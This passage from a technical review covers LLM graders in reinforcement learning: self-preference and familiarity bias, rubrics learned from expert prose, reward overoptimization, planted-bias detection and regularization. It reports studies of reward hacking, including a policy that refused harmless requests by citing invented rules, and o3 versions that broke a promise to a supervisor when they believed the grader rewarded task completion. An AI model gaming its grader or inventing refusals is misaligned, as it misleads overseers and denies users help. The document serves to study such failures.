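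Other studies that control for quality find that the bias varies in direction as well as size. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 graders on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured the other model's, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own text. *Play Favorites* (2025), which used human scores as the standard, found that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own text. The studies used different methods, so the two versions can't be compared cleanly, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a result for one version of a grader holds for the next.

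### Recognition and familiarity

A grader may be able to work out who wrote a response without being told. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which was its own. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated properties, such as length or the number of vowels, followed the same trend.

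The researchers then labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name, even when another source had written it. The labels had no clear effect on their choices in the other collection, or on Llama 2's choices in either. A belief about authorship can therefore change a verdict, but the experiment doesn't show that graders normally rely on such beliefs.

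Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that graders like text they find familiar. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model would have expected the text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a letter a probability of 1/10, the letter's perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it was generated by choosing tokens to which the model gave high probability. A sentence about the afternoon the father spent looking for a neighbour's tortoise would have a higher perplexity than "he will be deeply missed".

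Wataoka and colleagues tested eight graders on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time, the largest gap among the eight graders. Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the pairs that GPT-4 lost may have been harder to judge.

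Most of the open models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than human judges did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most graders picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Familiarity could therefore explain the apparent self-preference. This explanation remains untested on GPT-4, the grader with the largest bias, because its perplexities were unavailable.

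Familiarity may not fully explain this bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts of similar perplexity, using a ratio that equals 1 when a grader gives its own text no more undeserved credit than it gives other texts. Among the most familiar texts, the ratio was 1.03 for clinical conversations but 1.48 for code. On the code tasks, the bias was also stronger when the grader identified the text as its own.

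If graders favour only text they recognise as their own, a different model can grade style without that bias. If they favour predictable text, a second model trained on similar data may have much the same preferences, and both may undervalue something as unexpected as the tortoise.

### Graders and their relatives

Developers often train a policy to imitate a stronger model's responses, and the policy picks up some of that model's habits. If that model later serves as the grader, it may reward those habits. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem preference leakage in a 2025 paper. They found that graders favoured related models, including models from the same family and models that had learned from the grader's output.

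Most estimates of how much graders favour models from their own family are modest. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as both respondents and graders. After allowing for how strict each grader was and how often each respondent failed, it found that graders were slightly more lenient towards their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each grader's verdicts on smaller models from its own family with other graders' verdicts on the same models. The Gemma and Llama graders gave models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other graders did, while the Qwen grader gave its family a win rate 2.8 points lower.

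Models prefer model-written text in general much more strongly than they prefer their own over other models'. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, academic papers and films. Each of the five had also written one set of descriptions, so *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) could separate a model's preference for its own text from its preference for any model's. On products, the models chose their own description over the human one in 78.8% of trials and another model's over the human one in 77.5%. Across products, papers and films, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

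By contrast, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people did so in 36%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses an interest in the question as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. A self-preference of two or three points could also have gone undetected. Still, the models' shared preference was more than ten times as large as any preference specific to one model.

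### Training with a grader from the same family

Unlike a uniform bonus for the policy's own text, a bonus for familiar wording doesn't cancel out within a GRPO group. Suppose the grader's score is a fair reward r(y) plus a bonus of c · log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing response y. This is roughly what to expect if the grader and the policy are close relatives and find the same text familiar. Substituting this score into the earlier formula for a fully trained policy with KL penalty strength β gives

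π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β) · exp(r(y) ÷ β)

If c equals β, the exponent is 2. If the starting policy was three times as likely to write a conventional letter as an unusual one of equal quality, the trained policy is nine times as likely to do so. The bonus shifts probability from rare responses to common ones, even though the grader rates the unusual letter's content no lower.

If the grader comes from another model family, the bonus depends on how familiar the text is to that grader, so the policy moves towards the grader's typical wording. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the two families' habits differ. The formula only illustrates the mechanism, because Wataoka and colleagues measured the preference for familiar text in finished comparisons and did not train a policy on it.

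A closely related grader can pass on more than style. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders with a hidden trait, such as a preference between two animals, passed it to policies through their scores. The effect was clearest when the grader came from the policy's own model, and sharing only a model family made little difference. In one set of runs, the average shift towards the trait was 0.041 on the paper's scale with a grader from the same model, −0.007 with one from a different model in the same family, and 0.012 with one from another family.

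### Graders compared with skilled readers

A shared taste for model-written text would be harmless if good readers had it too. In several recent tests they didn't.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and a Qwen grader compare literature reviews written by people and models. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the grader gave those drafts an overall Elo rating of 310, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of about ten to one, so with a gap of 2,180 points the grader would almost never prefer a human draft to one by GPT-5.2. The grader agreed moderately well with the experts about which reviews covered the right papers, but much less about structure and whether the evidence supported the claims.

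In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), graders rated the novelty of research hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average of 6.67 to hypotheses written by models and 4.36 to those written by scientists. Nothing in the study's more than 25,000 expert ratings supported that gap.

*Aligning Autoresearch*, by researchers at Meta, is the most direct test of prose. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from a well-written computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote and graded sections, and each grader saw every pair in both orders. The graders chose the model's section over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and grader. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for the section, the model's version scored higher every time.

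The rubrics made matters worse because they listed the paper's claims, methods and results. A section that mentioned everything scored well, and the expert lost points for deliberately leaving out details. Like the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, these rubrics rewarded coverage, even though the two versions here were about equally long.

### Learning rubrics from expert prose

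Meta's remedy is to learn the criteria from examples of good human writing. The method, called expert-aligned rubrics, assumes that the expert's passage is better than the model's and looks for criteria that say so:

1. A model reads the text around a missing passage and writes a rubric for it, following a set of general instructions.
2. A grader uses the rubric to score the expert's passage and a model's replacement.
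3. A second model sees the difference in scores and the cases where the expert lost, then revises the general instructions to favour the expert more.
4. After several rounds of revision, the policy trains on the resulting rubrics. The whole process then starts again with the improved policy as the expert's opponent.

Under the initial rubrics, expert sections from papers held back for testing scored 3.4 on average, 4.2 points below the model's 7.6. After five rounds of revision, the expert sections scored 2.76 points above the model's. The revised rubrics gave less weight to coverage and more to choosing the right details, economy, and doing the job of the section.

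Such rubrics could end up detecting human authorship instead of good writing. The researchers told the revising model to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but it may not have followed that instruction. A test on papers of different quality provides stronger evidence. The rubrics put well-written human papers 1.39 points ahead of GPT-5.6, middling ones 0.95 ahead and poorly written ones 0.37 ahead. Rubrics that detected only human authorship would not be expected to separate the three groups.

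Meta then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. A larger Qwen model graded its responses during training, and GPT-5.6 graded the finished models, on a scale where the expert originals score 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

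As a precaution, the paper-writing score is the lowest of three, one for each successive set of rubrics. After one round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on but only 7.0 on the next set, where the untrained model had scored 10.4. It had learned to satisfy one set of criteria at the expense of other qualities. A second round of training reversed most of this drop. The story and Wikipedia scores lack this safeguard because they come from the same kind of rubric that the policy had trained on.

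Eight of the ten models tested, including the untrained Qwen model, scored above the experts on the second set of rubrics. Meta had tuned that set to separate experts from one particular policy after its first round of training, and the rubrics didn't separate experts from models with other faults.

The story rubrics also did not capture changes in style that a program could count. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human-written text and 13 in the untrained model's. After training, the model's average was 27, and it used semicolons more than nine times as often as before. When Meta added a computed reward for matching the human text on such features, the average fell to 20 words and semicolon use returned to the human rate. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this reward.

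A good rubric also needs a capable grader. Even with the learned rubrics, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rated model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones, while stronger graders favoured the human-written ones. Meta suspects that the grader used in training was too weak for the Wikipedia task, where the policy improved least.

### The evidence behind "solved"

When Meta announced the work in September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem". AI slop here means the fluent but poor prose that models tend to produce. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for this claim was 38 judgements.

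The researchers judged the texts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's for 16 of 18 sections of their own papers and for 19 of 20 story continuations. Coin flips would favour the trained model in at least 16 of 18 sections less than once in a thousand attempts, so these readers did like its writing better. They criticised the untrained model for cramming a whole paper into each section and for similes such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth".

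Neither comparison included the expert originals, so the judgements are evidence that training on these rubrics improved a mid-sized model, but they don't test whether its prose now matches an expert's. The readers had also designed the method and may have had its criteria in mind when they chose. *Aligning Autoresearch* calls the study small and preliminary.

### Learning from edits and from votes

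Expert originals and model replacements can differ in almost everything, so it is hard to tell what a rubric derived from them measures. In a 2025 paper on edit-based writing rewards, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues used a narrower contrast. They trained reward models on paragraphs written by language models and the same paragraphs after professional writers had edited them. Both versions make more or less the same points in the same order, so the differences are mostly things the editor thought needed fixing.

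On 4,729 judgements of writing quality, leading general models did little better than chance, while the best of these reward models reached 74% accuracy. Nine experienced writers preferred its selections 66% of the time when it chose among several revisions of a draft. This approach suits clichés and padding, which an editor can cut. It probably teaches less about what a paragraph should have said, because an editor usually works with the material on the page.

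LitBench, a dataset also from 2025, pairs short stories that people wrote in response to the same Reddit prompt and labels them by readers' votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models tested, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs, and reward models trained on the dataset reached 78%. These graders could usually identify the more popular story when both authors were human. This is some evidence that poor results on pairs of human and model writing reflect a bias towards model-written text rather than a complete inability to judge prose, although the tasks and graders differ.

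### Weighing the remedies

Hiding who wrote a response is easy but does little to stop graders favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answers higher than outside graders ranked them, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. A training run usually hides authorship already, since the grader sees just the prompt and the response.

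Using a grader from another family guards against preference leakage and the transfer of hidden traits, but does much less about a taste that the families share. *CoEval* (2026) dropped every grader from the same company as the model under test and found no measurable change in the results. In Meta's test, graders favoured model-written sections whether or not the graders had written them. Panels that mix families have the same limit where their members make the same mistakes.

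Removing stylistic differences works better for comparing content than for judging style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style, according to Żatuchin's review of the literature, but this would erase the differences that a grader of style has to judge. Reversing the verdicts is no better. A grader may give a letter a low score because it is original or because it is incoherent, and a policy rewarded for low scores could produce incoherence much more easily.

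Human text is the most promising of these remedies because it provides information that another model's opinion can't. But someone has to choose whose writing to use. Meta used published papers, fiction by authors with credentials such as Pulitzer and Nobel prizes, and Wikipedia articles that editors had rated highly. Each reflects what a particular institution admires. A reader who wants the whole argument in the introduction might prefer the crowded one that Meta's researchers disliked, and the Reddit users behind LitBench might vote against a prizewinner.

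Sometimes a grader disagrees with people only because it applies a different standard. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 just gave a list, while GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings before giving one. People preferred the direct answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, but both answers were good, and it would be odd to call either preference a mistake.

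This argument is a reason not to treat expert taste as the correct one, but it doesn't show that the graders' taste is correct. Choosing between two product descriptions takes no literary training, yet people picked GPT-4's only about a third of the time. The graders' preferences differed from those of both the experts in the literature-review test and the people who compared product descriptions.

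The developer needs an anchor that comes from the readers the policy will write for. For condolence letters, a collection of letters that bereaved people kept because they helped may be a better anchor than prizewinning prose. Many of those letters will contain stock phrases such as "he will be deeply missed".

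## What training against a grader does to the policy

Many of the biases measured so far are small. A grader might overrate letters containing "he will be deeply missed" by a fraction of a point. That would hardly matter to someone using the grader once to choose between two drafts, but in training it can change most of what the policy writes.

### How a small bias grows

The earlier formula for a fully trained policy under a KL penalty, which weights each response's starting probability by e^(reward ÷ β), also gives the share of responses that will have a particular feature:

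new share = p · e^(b ÷ β) ÷ [p · e^(b ÷ β) + 1 − p]

Here p is the share of the starting model's responses that have the feature, b is the undeserved bonus the grader gives it, and β is the penalty weight. The formula assumes that responses with and without the feature otherwise earn the same scores.

Suppose 5% of the starting model's condolence letters contain the stock phrase, and the grader overrates those letters by 0.2. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, and after training the phrase appears in 28% of letters. Halving β squares the multiplier, to about 55, and raises the share to 74%.

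| Share before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 75% |

If a feature occurs in one in a thousand of the starting model's letters, a developer who reads 100 of them will probably not see it. But after training with a weak enough penalty, three quarters of the policy's letters can have it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to estimate the damage before training. The developer samples responses from the starting model and scores each one with both the training grader and a more trusted reference. The developer then averages the reference scores, weighting each response in proportion to e^(grader's score ÷ β). Subtracting the unweighted average from this one gives the change in reference reward that optimal training would produce. The estimate can't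 account for faults that never appear in the sample, so it is likely to miss rare ones.

The same paper, from researchers at Apple, proves that the harm from a grader's errors grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/β. These results describe a limit, and in the paper's experiments on summarisation and safety, policies trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO gained much less reward than the optimum for the same drift from the starting model.

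The formula gives the end point of training but not the speed. GRPO learns about a feature only from groups in which some responses have it and others don't. With eight responses to a prompt, about a third of groups are mixed when the feature appears in 5% of responses. Fewer than 1% are mixed when it appears in 0.1% of responses, and almost all are when it appears in half. A rare exploit can therefore stay rare for hundreds of steps and then spread quickly.

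### Rising proxy rewards and falling reference rewards

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the first systematic curves of this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one model as the gold standard and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As they optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. Because the gold standard was a model, they could track its score throughout without hiring human graders.

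Liu and colleagues followed the same design in March 2026, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps against graders of 1.7 to 14 billion. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning grader ended in reward hacking. Most reached the maximum training reward of 9 while their gold-standard scores fell. With larger graders, gold-standard scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter grader.

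With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who didn't read the responses would have taken this for success. The researchers inspected over 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter grader. In all of them, the policy declined a harmless request, cited a rule that didn't exist, and added text vouching for the refusal. The gold-standard grader kept giving such responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the pattern.

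The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This score ranked the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39%, but another policy trained with a pairwise reasoning grader scored 86%. The two policies that started from Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, so the exploit apparently depended on the starting model as well as the grader.

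Accuracy alone doesn't explain why the reasoning graders led to a different outcome. When Liu and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning grader rubrics written by the gold-standard model, its agreement with the gold standard (alpha) rose to 0.897, slightly above the best reasoning grader's 0.893. Policies trained with it still showed ordinary reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning graders that had never imitated the gold-standard model's reasoning did too, although the 4-billion-parameter version of these graders agreed with the gold standard almost as well as the grader of the same size that had imitated it (0.851 against 0.859).

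Policies also received higher gold-standard scores when their graders had learned to write longer analyses, of about 980 tokens rather than 200 or 43. One explanation is that a grader trained on the gold standard's full reasoning becomes a close copy of it, including its weaknesses. A policy that learns to score well with the copy would then score well with the gold standard too, whether or not its responses are good.

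### Planting a known bias

An ordinary grader has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a grader's score. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the planted feature is present, 0 if not)

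A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model assigns the clean score using a rubric, and a second copy of the model checks for the planted feature. The four features tested were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself and a particular layout. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions.

Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The exceptions were the runs with blessing phrases in instruction following and with layout in health. For the six runs, the researchers defined the onset of hacking as the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

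| Task | Planted feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good responses and in the others during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. If 20% of good responses and 30% of the others contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio would be 0.58.

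Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower ratios, probably because an update that rewards a good response also rewards whatever else the response contains. Self-praise occurred mostly in weaker responses, so rewarding quality initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to distinguish this explanation from simpler ones, such as how often each feature appeared at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest rarity as the reason the policy did not exploit two of the planted biases.

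After onset, the feature's share usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the starting model produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% to 100%. Raising the layout's share from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

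The planted biases also made the policies worse at their tasks. Training on health questions with the clean score raised the policy's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Such damage could go unnoticed on a general benchmark like Arena-Hard, where the instruction-following policy scored 10.5 when trained with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 when trained on the clean score. A language model also grades Arena-Hard, and the researchers suspect it shares some of the preferences they planted.

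They then built a detection agent, a language model that searches the training logs for the onset. It can see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the planted feature. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs and narrows down when it began to spread. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of the error came from the slow-spreading layout. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

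All six runs contained a hack, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias. A real grader might start to overvalue lists, flattery and length at about the same time, which would make the change harder to trace.

### The grader's skill and the gap to the policy

Meta advised using a grader clearly more capable than the policy, which suggests that the gap in capability protects against hacking. Alternatively, protection may depend on the grader's own skill, whatever policy it grades. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a separate single-author study, compares these explanations using grade-school mathematics problems. The graders did not see the correct answers, but Wang used the answer key to count every wrong solution they accepted.

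The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and training used GRPO without a KL penalty. Wang measured a grader's skill by how often it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. For the smaller policy, which began with 33% accuracy on problems held back for testing, three graders from the same family gave these results:

| Grader size | Grader's skill | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
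|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Wang's experiments showed little sign of the initial benefit that appears in Gao's curves before further optimisation does harm. Across all 12 pairings of a policy and a grader, average accuracy on the test problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang trained the larger policy on the answer key itself, accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so for that policy the lack of benefit was due to the grader. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key.

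To test whether the gap between grader and policy provided the protection, Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance: a 3-billion-parameter grader with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and a 7-billion-parameter grader with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The first grader had the larger lead over its policy, both in size (as a ratio) and in measured skill. But its false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second grader. A second comparison gave the same result on a smaller scale.

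Across the 12 pairings, more skilled graders ended up accepting fewer wrong solutions (a correlation of −0.69). The gap was less strongly related to how many wrong solutions graders accepted, and that relation could have been due to chance. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many of the problems. The results therefore provide little evidence about graders much weaker than the policy, the case that worries developers most.

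A grader's size also doesn't guarantee its skill. Of three graders with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen model was the hardest to fool, the Llama model was easier, and the OLMo model was nearly as easy to fool as much smaller ones. The wrong solutions that graders accepted were often ordinary and fluent. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, 5 + 8 + 28, which the policy gave as 31 instead of 41.

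### What a helpfulness grader improved and damaged

Training against a grader can improve a policy in general while damaging abilities that the reward doesn't cover. This is harder to recognise than reward hacking that makes the policy worse at the task it trains on. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) document such a case in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a report on the Indian company Gnani.AI's model for English and eight Indian languages. The experiment used a branch of the model that the company didn't release.

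The developers trained a 26-billion-parameter grader to compare two responses for helpfulness. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the developers arranged them in a ring so that the grader compared each one with its two neighbours. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for all pairs. Each response appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancelled out position bias.

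Training against this grader raised the policy's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 13.2 points and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 8.8. Mathematics improved by 2.7 points, and instruction following in Indian languages by 4.4. But on questions that ask for a short answer copied from a passage, the policy lost 24 to 38 points. The policy still gave the answer about as often as before, but had begun to put it in a sentence.

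These benchmarks use F1, which combines recall (the share of the expected words that appear in the response) with precision (the share of the response's words that were expected). If the expected answer is two words and the policy puts them in a 14-word sentence, recall is 100% but precision is 14%, so F1 is only 25%. A reader might well prefer the full sentence in conversation, but a program that copies the answer into a database needs only the two words.

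The damage to translation was more serious. When the task called for English, the share of responses written in the English alphabet fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, because the policy often copied the source text. The developers included a reward for using the right script, but it evidently didn't prevent this.

The developers also had trouble controlling how long the policy reasoned before answering. The grader couldn't see that reasoning, so its length drifted. They first gave a bonus to the shortest reasoning in each group, and the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the grader's scores rose. Rewarding a target length still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the policy's score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. Penalising only reasoning above a generous limit worked, because the policy earned no extra reward for writing less than that.

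Mixing in tasks with checkable answers seemed an obvious way to protect the policy's other abilities. The developers planned for such tasks to make up 30% of the prompts. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts get the same result is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. If the policy solves a problem 98% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will be correct about 72% of the time. The training system discarded 35% to 49% of the groups with checkable answers, but none of the groups scored by the grader, because the grader always had to rank one response above another. Groups with checkable answers were meant to make up 30% of the training data but fell to about 20%, and the developers stopped the run.

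Repairing the policy after training worked better. Raj and colleagues had the damaged policy write responses, then trained it to match the probabilities that the model from before training against the grader gave to each word. This recovered 81% of the losses on six benchmarks. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but it lost a few points on some tasks that had needed no repair.

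In another test, the developers extended the parameter change from training further in the same direction. Scores on the short-answer questions fell again, by an average of 36% of the loss that training had caused. Averaging the parameters from before and after training recovered 41% of that loss. The losses thus grew with how far the parameters had moved, at least on these tasks.

The report doesn't show how much of the improvement people would notice. Another language model supplied most of the grader's preference labels, and the developers haven't checked the grader against human preferences in Indian languages.

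### Restraining the optimisation

If drift from the starting model does the damage, the natural remedy is to limit it, but researchers disagree about how useful the KL penalty is for this. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory, a grader's errors do exponentially more harm as the penalty's weight, β, falls, which favours using the penalty. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on length, a policy trained with the penalty also won more comparisons than one trained without it.

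Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning grader and, using the gold-standard score, found reward hacking at every weight. They note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable improvement in the gold-standard score. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the penalty slows training and that some recent models are trained without it when the rewards are computed by rules.

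Part of this disagreement may come from the scale of the reward. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a feature worth one standard deviation counts as a full point. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of that feature by e¹⁰, or more than 20,000. A β of 0.1 is therefore a weak restraint, and Liu and colleagues tried nothing stronger. A β of 1 would reduce the multiplier to 2.7, but it would hold back deserved advantages just as much, as with the padded letters.

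Ackermann and colleagues try to restrain the policy only where the grader is likely to be wrong. Their reasoning starts from pairs of nearly identical responses. If two letters differ only in a heading and the grader scores them three points apart, at least one of the scores must be wrong, assuming that true quality changes gradually. Exploits of this kind form sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the response makes a large difference to the score. The method, gradient regularization, steers training away from such peaks by maximising

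expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the restraint. To estimate the extra term, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, recomputes it and compares the two gradients.

In one test by Ackermann and colleagues, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics problems with a grader that could see the correct answers. Under ordinary training, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the grader, and true accuracy collapsed. With gradient regularization, accuracy didn't collapse and the policy ended up better than before. They also report that gradient regularization gave higher win rates than a KL penalty when training on human preferences, although a GPT model judged those comparisons.

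The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. It also doesn't cover cases where the grader is wrong over a wide, flat region, and some style biases may be of this kind. If each stock phrase adds a little to a letter's score, the score rises gradually, with no sharp peak to avoid. The method looks better suited to countering tricks that depend on an exact format than to correcting a grader's general bias toward long or flattering letters.

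A simpler approach is early stopping, where the developer ends training, or goes back to an earlier version of the policy, before the hacking does much harm. This works when a reference reward has a clear peak, as it did with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning graders. With their reasoning graders, the gold-standard score gave no reason to stop, because the exploit raised it too.

The first sign of hacking isn't a reliable signal to stop either. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the grader became noticeably easier to fool before the policy's accuracy on its training problems peaked, so by that measure stopping then would have been too soon. Gnani.AI's developers used an early version of the policy, from step 20, to limit drift, but it had already become worse at short answers and translation.

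### Policies that reason about the grader

So far, an exploit has had to turn up by chance before training could make it common. A policy that can work out what its grader rewards might produce the rewarded feature straight away. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this tendency in versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

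The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version of o3 on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, in which the grader and the developers disagreed. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one coding convention and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the two conventions were swapped.

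If each copy then wrote code in the style its own documents attributed to the grader, its beliefs about the grader must have affected its behaviour. The researchers repeated this for three conventions, such as single or double quotation marks, and also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and fictional EU laws. Over o3's training, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences across 14 coding tests. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

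Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

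Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened this tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing loops rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, but found none adequate. The increase was clear on two of their four main coding tests but smaller and less certain on the other two. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

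That limit matters for graders of style and helpfulness, which the study did not cover. Coding tasks often contain obvious clues about the grading, such as tests that the program must pass, whereas a request for a condolence letter contains almost none. But a policy that has trained on thousands of letters under one grader has had many chances to learn what that grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model trained mainly on conversations may be most aware of what earns reward in conversations.

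## Combining several graders into one reward

A policy trained against one grader can exploit whatever that grader overrates. If a second grader doesn't share the weakness, combining the two should make the exploit earn less reward. How well this works depends on where the graders' errors come from and on the rule for combining their scores.

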